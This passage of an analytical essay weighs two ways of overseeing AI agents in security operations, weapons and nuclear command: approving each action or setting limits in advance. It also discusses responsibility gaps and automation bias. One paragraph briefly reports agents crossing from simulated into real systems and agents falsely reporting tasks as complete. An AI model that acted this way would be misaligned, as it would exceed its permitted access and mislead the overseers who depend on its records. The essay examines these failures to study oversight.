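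The person who sets the agenda then has what Baum and colleagues call **strict moral answerability**. She must justify what the agent did even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She can't excuse herself by saying that she never saw the message, since she chose to delegate without seeing each one. She has to show that the agenda was adequate to her role and that she inspected and revised it properly. They say nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until someone can oversee it in this way. They still leave room for approval, because the agenda specifies when a person must step in.

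Armed forces already set limits in advance for some weapons. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and some supervised defensive weapons, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, don't need a special senior review. The International Committee of the Red Cross is much more worried about these weapons, but it has also proposed limits. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to require human supervision of the others and restrict their types of target, duration, area and scale.

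After July's break-in at Hugging Face, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advised that every high-risk agent have a named human owner with authority to shut it down. Help Net Security endorses this advice in its article about Petrov. An owner who can stop an agent doesn't have to approve each action, so the advice is closer to setting limits in advance than the article's title suggests. Limits are also routine in security operations centres. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 76% of organisations used predefined playbooks, which are written sequences of steps, to automate the path from detection to response.

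### How fast attackers and defenders move

The practical reason to set limits in advance is that an attacker may move too fast for people to approve each action. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. In criminal attacks it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

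*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant. Some criminals specialise in getting in and then pass the access to a second group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the access changes hands almost at once. The damage may come much later, which makes the drop less alarming than it looks.

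Defenders are slower. Lemon asked how long organisations take between detecting a confirmed threat and containing it:

| Time from detection to containment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Minutes | 41% | 40% |
| Hours | 33% | 38% |
| A day | 8% | 8% |
| Several days | 5% | 5% |

About half of organisations therefore take hours or longer to respond, while the average criminal intruder spreads in 29 minutes. The real gap is wider, because Lemon measures response time from detection, whereas CrowdStrike measures the intruder's 29 minutes from entry. The share of organisations that fully automate their response fell from 16% to 13%, which Lemon attributes to caution about false alarms and disruption to business. The survey had roughly 300 respondents, who estimated their own response times.

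These figures are a good reason to authorise some quick containment in advance. They are weaker evidence against requiring approval in general, because many intruders aren't in a hurry. In Mandiant's cases the median intruder was inside for 14 days, or 122 days for espionage, so an hour's wait for approval would rarely have mattered.

Approving an action also takes only seconds if somebody is awake. Most of the delay probably comes from working out what happened. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey and so a fairly weak source, puts the average investigation at about 75 minutes. If AI did the investigating, a person could approve much sooner, but would be relying on the AI's account of the case.

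### Who accepted the missed attacks?

Speed is a reason to automate actions, but SOCs also automate because of the number of alerts, and there the software mostly decides to do nothing. An invented example shows the scale. A SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and has ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. Between them they have 288,000 seconds, or 28.8 seconds for each alert. (That is a busy SOC, but Fuchs (2026) says that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day.)

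If AI closes 95% of the alerts, the analysts have just under ten minutes for each of the remaining 500. That is 20 times as long as if they reviewed every alert, but still far less than the 75 minutes in the vendor survey.

Suppose one in every thousand alerts the AI closes is a real attack. It closes 9,500 alerts a day, so it would miss 9.5 real attacks a day, or nearly 3,500 a year.

A vendor could describe this as 99.9% accuracy, but a buyer should ask what share of real attacks the system misses. If 20 of the day's 10,000 alerts are real attacks, the AI in the example, which is wrong about one in a thousand of its closures, misses almost half of the attacks every day. An AI that missed one in a thousand real attacks would miss one every fifty days. Software that closed every alert unread would miss every attack and still be 99.8% accurate by the vendor's measure.

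The SOC might still be right to use the AI. Analysts with 28.8 seconds per alert will miss attacks too, and Fuchs says that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. But it may be unclear who decided to accept 9.5 missed attacks a day. It could be the engineer who left the vendor's default setting in place, the SOC manager who wanted a shorter queue, or the board that wouldn't pay for more analysts, and quite possibly none of them ever saw the number.

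Rules that require a person to approve each action rarely cover the alerts that software closes, so they don't help establish who answers for attacks missed that way. Limits set in advance can establish this if they cover closures. If the manager of a security operations center signs a rule that specifies which alerts the software may close and how many missed attacks she expects, she answers for those attacks even though she never saw them. If her rule covers only isolating laptops and locking accounts, nobody has accepted the risk of missed attacks.

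She would also need to choose the class of alert carefully. Because hand-offs are now so quick, Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as signs that a more serious intrusion is coming. A filter trained on analysts' past habits may well have learned to close these alerts.

### Laptops, hospital systems and weapons

Isolating a laptop is the best case for setting limits in advance, because asking someone to approve it at three in the morning gains very little. If the software isolates one by mistake, an employee loses an hour or so before the help desk reconnects her, whereas an intruder may reach the rest of the network while the software waits for approval.

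Isolating laptops by mistake does little harm only when few are affected. In July 2024 one faulty automatic update to a widely used security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians could repair each machine, but in the meantime airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. A limit on isolating laptops therefore needs a maximum number as well as a list of permitted actions.

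Shutting down a hospital system is a harder case. Staff can restart a server that runs patient monitors, but they can't undo harm to a patient while it is off. That favours requiring approval, preferably from someone who knows which wards depend on the server, which a SOC analyst may not. But waiting can also do permanent harm. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups and the systems that run virtual machines, so that victims can't recover. A sensible compromise would let software block the deletion of backups at once but require it to get a person's approval before shutting down any clinical system.

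Even when a person must approve every action, someone has to decide in advance whether the system waits or acts if the approver doesn't respond, for example because their phone is off. So approval always depends on at least one limit, and whoever chose it should be accountable for the result.

The case for having a person approve each action is strongest for weapons that kill people, because nobody can undo a mistaken killing. But a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and shooting it down kills nobody if it really is a missile, so advance permission is easier to defend for missiles than for aircraft that might be carrying passengers.

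Governments have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

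These promises are political commitments rather than treaties, and they provide for no inspections. A later American president can also replace a posture review. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to set a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That strengthens the American promise but doesn't bind other countries.

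The American, British and French promises cover informing the decision to use nuclear weapons as well as making it, but the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. Petrov's job was to inform the decision. A state could give that job to software, leave its president to decide on the strength of the software's warning, and still claim to honour the 2024 statement.

### Approval without attention

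People who favour setting limits in advance object that approvers stop paying attention. An analyst who gets hundreds of requests a day, and agrees with nearly all of them, may approve the next one without reading it. She is then accountable for a decision she barely considered. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, but with 28.8 seconds for each alert, even a conscientious analyst couldn't check much.

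Paying attention may not be enough either. Crowley warns that SOCs using AI without structure or checks risk "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". The task force commander in 1988 may have listened carefully to Rogers, but he had nothing to check his report against.

Supporters of approval can reply that organisations should ask people less often and give them better evidence. Someone who gets three requests a night, all for serious actions, can think about each one. She should also see some evidence that the AI didn't select or summarise, and be able to refuse without getting into trouble. This is a good reply, but it concedes that approval is workable only when it covers a few actions, so limits have to cover the rest.

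### Cases nobody foresaw

Limits set in advance can allow harmful actions in circumstances that nobody anticipated. Suppose the SOC manager lets software isolate any staff laptop with signs of ransomware. One night it isolates a laptop that a technician has connected to a radiotherapy machine as a temporary repair. The action is within the limits, but no sensible person who knew about the repair would have approved it.

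Agents can also break their limits. Help Net Security reports that after July's break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found some in which its models had crossed from simulated systems into real ones. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. False reports are particularly bad for limits set in advance, because the person who set them relies on the agent's record to revise them.

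Baum and colleagues propose handling unforeseen cases with escalation triggers, which stop the agent and call a person when, for example, the agent is too uncertain. They also expect that the first version of any agenda will be incomplete and that regular inspection will show what is missing. But a trigger based on uncertainty works only if the system detects that something is unusual. In the radiotherapy case, the system might classify the device as an ordinary infected laptop with high confidence.

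Caps on the number of actions are cruder and probably more reliable. A cap of twenty isolations an hour limits the damage from mistakes that nobody anticipated, because the software doesn't have to recognise them. But it wouldn't have prevented the cancellation of the radiotherapy session, and it would delay the response to a real outbreak on 500 laptops until a person lifted the cap. If the manager is strictly answerable, she must still account for the cancelled session, even if it would be unfair to blame her.

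### What evidence would favour one over the other

A simple calculation shows what researchers would need to measure. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposed actions that are wrong, *H* the harm done by a wrong action, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops, and *D* the average harm from delaying a correct action. Leaving aside the approver's time and any good actions she blocks, approval is worthwhile when

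*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *D*

Suppose 5% of proposed actions are wrong, the approver stops half of those, and delaying a correct action costs £500 on average (all figures are invented). If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, approval prevents an average of £5 of harm per proposal but adds £475 in delay costs, so setting limits in advance is much better. If wrongly shutting down a hospital system does £1 million of harm, approval prevents £25,000 of harm per proposal for the same £475. But if the approver stops only 1% of the wrong proposals, approval prevents just £500 of harm per proposal even at the hospital, barely more than the delay costs.

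The most important unknown is how many errors approvers stop. A security operations centre could measure this by planting harmless events that look like attacks, along with test attacks that spread. It could then require approval for a randomly chosen half of the proposed laptop isolations and let the rest go ahead. The results would favour approval if approvers stopped many wrong isolations and the test attacks spread little in the meantime. If approvers accepted almost everything while the attacks spread, limits set in advance would be better. Hospitals would have to rely on exercises to test approval of shutdowns, and for nuclear launches there is no record from which to count errors.

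Limits need to be tested separately, by measuring how often agents exceed them and how much harm agents do while staying within them. If permitted actions often caused serious harm, requiring people to approve more actions would be justified, even where approval is slow.

Some supporters of approving each action wouldn't choose between the two approaches by comparing error rates, at least for weapons. They believe that a person should make the decision to kill another person, even if software would make fewer mistakes. Lower error rates can't refute that view, because the view is about who has the right to decide.

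## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed when the machine errs

Some errors will get through whether people approve each action or set limits in advance. Suppose the clinic's alert filter misses a thief who logs in one night with a nurse's password, and by morning he has copied the patient records. The security contractor's SOC manager had tested the filter for a month before approving it, and the vendor had been honest about how often it misses attacks.

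The patients want to know whom to blame. Writers on this question usually use "responsible" to mean morally accountable. Some think the clinic's case is an example of a responsibility gap, a harm caused through a machine for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Others think there is no gap because the manager took a known risk. A third group would hold the contractor and the vendor responsible as organisations, partly to stop them from blaming whoever was on shift.

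### The argument that nobody could have known

The idea of a gap goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them. For ordinary machines, this gives clear answers. If someone's candle burns her house down, she is responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could expect that.

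A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that stranded him, and nobody could have found it by reading the system's neural network. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such mistakes beforehand, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks people can't supervise many of these machines, because the machines are too fast or have better information, and he doesn't expect society to give them up.

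The manufacturer knew that the lifts would occasionally go wrong. Matthias says in a footnote that a statistic such as 97% of lifts running close to their best doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss this knowledge too quickly, because the SOC manager also has only statistical foresight about her filter, and much of the later debate is about whether that is enough to hold someone responsible.

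His argument also fits some security tools better than others. A filter that retrains every week on analysts' decisions is a lot like the lift. But if a model's weights stay fixed between releases, the vendor can test the exact system its customers will run, though not on every alert they will receive.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a stronger conclusion by considering each candidate for blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft made no targeting error, but perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

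The programmer isn't to blame if she warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that makes its own choices will make some that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a harder case. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and we hold the officer who ordered the firing responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow answers that applying this rule to an autonomous weapon treats it as merely inaccurate, when in fact it chooses its own targets. The more it does so, the less the officer's orders determine whom it kills. He rules out holding the machine responsible because punishment requires something that can suffer. He argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, which is the least we owe our enemies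 and their families, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Whether anyone can fairly be blamed depends on how autonomous the machine is. Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, which has its own reasons for bombing prisoners, an alert filter has no reasons of its own for closing an alert. Sparrow expects even very advanced AI to fall in a grey area between a mechanism and a full moral agent. The artillery comparison looks about right for a filter.

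He also accepts that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But a pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile relies on a judgement she didn't make. This point matters more for intelligence warning than his previous one, because a minister who reads a summary of the reports that software ranked highest is in the same position.

### Four gaps instead of one

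In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias described only one of four gaps. They use "moral accountability" to mean being able to answer when other people ask why, which is narrower than being open to blame.

| Gap | What is missing | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what she intended, knew or controlled | Everyone took care, and the records are gone |
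| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The analyst can't tell the nurse why the filter ignored the login |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its conduct to those who oversee it | The health authority can't find out how the vendor's filter ranks alerts |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | The engineer who tunes the filter thinks only about the length of the queue |

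The gaps have different causes, and the gap in public accountability often arises when discretion moves out of public view. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to decide their cases, but software has transferred many of those choices to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A warning office takes a similar risk when it buys a vendor's filter to determine which reports an officer reads.

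Blame can be hard to assign even without machine learning. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them is clearly at fault. AI adds more contributors and makes their contributions harder to trace.

The distinction is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. If an inquiry proved that the SOC manager had been reckless, the patients would have someone to blame, but they might still not know why the filter ignored the login. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

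### The argument that somebody chose the risk

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs argued that even if autonomous systems leave responsibility gaps, the gaps needn't trouble us. He asked people who warn of them to say exactly when one arises and why it would be bad.

The first request is awkward for Matthias. The SOC manager couldn't know which attacks her filter would miss, but she knew that it would miss some. A man who lets an untrained guard dog loose in a car park can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted whom it would bite. It seems clear who is to blame in either case. If the manager's risk was unreasonable, she is to blame for taking it, and if it was reasonable, only the thief is to blame.

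Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument in 2016. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report it, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when the engineers took every reasonable precaution. It could accept similar failures from AI if people set the tolerance for failure as low as the technology allows and reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person.

*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) starts from emotions such as resentment. It argues that anger at a car for breaking down is misplaced, that we should be equally detached about AI systems, and that these systems therefore don't undermine the way we hold people responsible. This gives the patients a good reason not to resent the filter, but it doesn't identify which person they should resent instead.

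Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity if it bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, and Königs could avoid it by choosing a different term.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply much more convincingly that the comparison with bridges assumes we know what reasonable care is. Civil engineers have standards for it, so an inquiry can check whether they met them. For AI, people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care. Was a month of testing enough? Should the SOC manager have tested the filter again when the vendor updated it, or when attackers changed their methods? Until someone settles such questions, a manager can say that the risk she took was reasonable, and nobody can show that she is wrong.

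The critics' answer works only once security teams have standards of care, and many of those are still unwritten. Even without them, a manager who never asked for the miss rate is clearly to blame for not asking. A manager who did everything right can still owe the patients an explanation, which is close to what Baum and colleagues mean by strict moral answerability.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite John Danaher's worry that when nobody deserves blame, the desire for a culprit may lead people to scapegoat someone.

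The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term **moral crumple zone** for a human operator who takes the blame for a system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the companies behind it.

One of her original cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators also concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found that they had made the accident much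 worse. It also criticised their training and the control room's design, and found that nobody had passed on the lessons of a similar incident at another plant eighteen months earlier.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and started again when he briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

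The operators in both cases made mistakes. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. But "human error" is a poor summary of either accident, because designers and managers had decided what the operators would see and how well prepared they would be. An analyst who has 28.8 seconds for each alert, and whose name goes on every closure, is in much the same position.

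There is a good case for holding the contractor and its suppliers responsible. They chose the filter and the number of analysts, could have paid for more testing, and profit from the arrangement. In medicine, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" as a solution when opaque AI influences an outcome.

### Does blaming the organisation make anyone careful?

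Blame can be shared so widely that nobody feels it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less reason they have to work safely.

Suppose that a breach would cost the contractor £1 million, which it would take in equal parts from the bonuses of its 200 employees. An engineer notices that a weekend's work on the filter would cut the chance of a breach by one percentage point. This is worth £10,000 to the company but only £50 to her. Unless someone asks her to do it, or she thinks about the patients, she may well go away for the weekend. (All the figures are invented.)

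But the company has £10,000 at stake, which gives it a reason to ask her. Collective responsibility can therefore lead people to take care, but only if managers assign specific jobs to individuals. Someone has to be in charge of the filter's miss rate, with time to work on it and a boss who asks about it. Managers won't arrange this if the loss never affects them, for example because an insurer covers it all and doesn't raise the premium.

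The vendor also needs a reason to look for misses, because if it sells the same filter to hundreds of SOCs, it can learn about far more of them than any one customer can. It has little reason to look if it loses nothing when the filter fails.

If managers pass all the blame down to the night shift, they recreate the moral crumple zone. It seems fair to blame each person only for what she could have changed. The analyst can answer for misreading an alert she had time to read. If she didn't have time, the blame belongs to whoever decided how many analysts to employ.

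### Three reviewers and a missed referral

A committee can produce a responsibility gap without any software. Suppose a company refers a threat to the police only if it is both credible and imminent. Three reviewers consider a message and vote on whether to refer it.

| Reviewer | Credible? | Imminent? | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
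| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly. Most think the threat is credible and most think it is imminent, but they vote two to one against referral. Philosophers call this a "discursive dilemma". If the sender then attacks someone, which reviewer is responsible for the missed referral?

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines responsibility precisely. Someone is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the others did. If nobody had such an action, there is a *responsibility gap*, also called a responsibility void. If several people had one, responsibility is *diffuse*, and each of them can blame the others.

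Suppose first that the reviewers vote at the same moment. If Ben had voted yes, the referral would have gone through. But he couldn't *guarantee* it, because Asha and Chloe might both have voted no. The same is true of the other two, so on this definition nobody is responsible. That would be so even if all three had voted no.

Now suppose that they vote one after another, and each sees the earlier votes.

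| When Asha votes | Who could have guaranteed a referral | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben and Chloe | Diffusion |
| Second | Whoever votes last | One person responsible |
| Last | Nobody | Gap |

If Asha votes first, only one more yes is needed, and either Ben or Chloe can cast it. If the order is Ben, Asha, Chloe, the vote is tied one to one when Chloe's turn comes, so she alone decides. If Asha votes last, Ben and Chloe have already decided the outcome. Neither of them could have guaranteed a referral when they voted, since each would still have needed someone else's vote.

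The reviewers hold the same opinions in every row and the company ignores the same threat, yet the number of responsible people falls from two to one to none, so counterfactual responsibility is a bad measure of blame. It doesn't depend on whether Chloe had good grounds to think the threat wasn't credible. It is much better as a test of whether a procedure gives anyone the power to prevent a mistake.

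Jiang and Naumov also mention a "seeing-to-it" form of responsibility, which falls on a person whose action guaranteed the bad outcome. The second person to vote no always bears this responsibility if the reviewers vote in turn, but nobody does if they vote simultaneously, because a single no can't block a referral.

The company could have the reviewers vote on each condition and then apply its rule to the two majorities. In this case it would refer the threat. But a gap would remain when the procedure failed, because no reviewer can guarantee two majorities.

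A duty officer who sees the votes and can overrule them would close the gap. Whenever the company fails to refer a threat, she could have referred it, and nobody else could have guaranteed a referral. Jiang and Naumov point out that a single decision-maker, or "dictator", always avoids both gaps and diffusion. They also cite a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, in the discursive dilemma, a procedure must be a dictatorship if it has no gaps and avoids making different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. The duty officer is likely to end up in the moral crumple zone, however, unless the company gives her the evidence and the time to disagree.

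Requiring two signatures doesn't close the responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by agreeing, so neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The same is true if the governor decides first. A company that refers threats only when an analyst and a lawyer both agree has the same gap.

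A procedure with three reviewers is easy to check for gaps by hand, but Jiang and Naumov prove that such checking is computationally hard in general, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order. A long decision chain of people and software may be too complicated to check completely.

### The Accountability Horizon

The preprint *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that no fair division of responsibility among individuals is possible above a certain level of AI autonomy. It gives each person and AI agent a share of responsibility for an outcome and requires the shares to satisfy four axioms.

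1. **Attributability.** Only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share must reach some minimum size.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem is about loops, in which people and AI agents react to one another. Each AI agent in a loop gets two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of hers. Multiply the two, and call the lowest result in the loop Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their shares can then add up to at most *n* × (1 − Λ). Nobody outside the loop can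 take the rest, because they had no effect on the outcome. So the shares can't reach 100% when

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can carry at most 30%, leaving 10% that nobody carries. Audits don't help, because they don't change what anyone could have foreseen. The formula held in simulations of 3,000 invented groups, but Tibebu and Shemtaga say this only checks the model's consistency, and they did not measure any real teams.

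The axioms would conflict for real security teams even if they used no AI. Suppose a SOC manager works alone and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that her rules will miss an attack. If they miss one, the foreseeability axiom limits her share of the blame to 0.1%, but the completeness axiom requires somebody to take the other 99.9%, and there is nobody else. Most security failures were unlikely when the decisions that led to them were made, so the two axioms would nearly always conflict. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict below their threshold by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%, which isn't true of unlikely harms.

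The limit of 1 − Λ also looks doubtful. If something happens 95% of the time anyway, anyone can foresee it with 95% confidence without knowing what the AI agent believes. An outcome can be predictable even when the agent isn't, so the proof seems to need a further assumption.

Attributability is a sensible axiom, but the model applies it only after the system is running. The manager who installed an agent and the vendor who built it may be outside the loop, in which case the model treats them as having no effect. In a real SOC they have a large effect, and an inquiry would probably question them first.

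Real institutions don't always want completeness. The Navy's investigators found nobody culpable for the *Vincennes* shooting. In Matthias's example, a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss rather than blaming the technician. Non-vacuity is the easiest axiom to meet, at least on paper, because a SOC can always name an owner.

Many teams are also outside the theorem's scope. If an AI drafts a report and a person reviews it, there is no loop unless the AI adapts to her response in the same round. An analyst who questions an AI investigator back and forth forms a loop of two, with a threshold of one-half. The AI would exceed that threshold only if, more than half the time, it acted outside what its supervisor would approve. As a rough comparison, the university's analysts deleted about 31% of their companion's recommended actions.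 If a SOC kept running an agent whose supervisor disapproved of most of its actions, it would be easy to identify someone to blame.

The formula also implies that larger loops can tolerate more autonomy, with a threshold of 0.9 for ten members, because more members can take a share of the responsibility. The problem of many hands suggests the opposite, since responsibility is harder to assign when more people contribute to an outcome.

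Tibebu and Shemtaga add that the impossibility they describe no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in relational traditions such as Ubuntu ethics. This is close to the argument for holding the organisation responsible, and it has the same problem of how to give the engineer a reason to work at the weekend.

### What the three positions agree on

On every view, someone can fairly be blamed if carelessness led to the error. Sparrow excuses the programmers only if they weren't negligent, and Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for a harm only if people took all reasonable precautions. Those who would blame the organisation also have carelessness in mind, such as poor training and warnings that nobody passed on.

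They also agree that the analyst on shift shouldn't be blamed. Matthias and Elish both think it unjust to blame people for machines they couldn't control, and those on Königs's side hold responsible whoever accepted the risk, which was the SOC manager.

The case in which everyone took reasonable care remains in dispute. The manager's signature may make her responsible for that night's theft, or only for accepting that thefts like it would sometimes happen. But nobody in this debate denies that she decided to use the filter, and the patients can ask her why. Even if Sparrow is right, there is a human decision to criticise. If it is wrong to use a weapon because nobody could answer for its killings, an officer who uses it anyway has done something wrong before it kills anyone.

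## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Human approval protects people only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Reviewers can make two kinds of error. An **error of commission** is following a machine's wrong advice, such as locking out a surgeon because software misidentified her as a thief. An **error of omission** is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The clinic lost its patient records through an error of omission, since the filter raised no alert and nobody checked for a problem.

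### What reviewers have to answer for

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people catch more of a machine's errors when they expect to account for their own work. Students flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Some were held accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded or how well they steered, and the rest were not held accountable for anything. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy made students less likely to miss the events the aid missed or to follow its wrong instructions, but accountability for speed or steering didn't help.

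*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an earlier experiment by the same group in which 80 students each had to respond to 100 events in a flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students with only the gauges and map missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that those instruments were always right, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six.

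Students who used the aid guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, but this distrust didn't protect them from its errors. The aid was still worth having, because they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

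Reminding people that they are responsible isn't enough either. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied people choosing job applicants with help from an AI system. Telling them that the system made errors led them to check its output more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent, which suggests that they thought more but doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes.

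So writing "the analyst is accountable" in a policy probably does little by itself. What the analyst is accountable for seems to matter more. A SOC that judges analysts by how many tickets they close is holding them accountable for speed, and accountability for speed didn't help the students.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment by national security researchers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

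Respondents who knew a little about AI relied on its advice the most. They changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

These percentages measure reliance rather than error, because changing a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as changing a right answer to a wrong one. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

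Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier aircraft, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares of all rounds, including rounds in which the advice was right.)

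Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusted for this, but it couldn't adjust for the three years between the two surveys, when chatbots became commonplace.

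The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure looks doubtful. It should cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the paper counts 1,592 rejections by the public, almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is about 1,580). If they were all included, many of the people who "rejected" the advice already agreed with it. The rates for following wrong advice would then be too low, because they would include people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

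Neither experiment used a real AI system. They also could not measure omissions, because respondents had to judge every aircraft whether or not the AI provided any information about it.

### Security analysts and phishing emails

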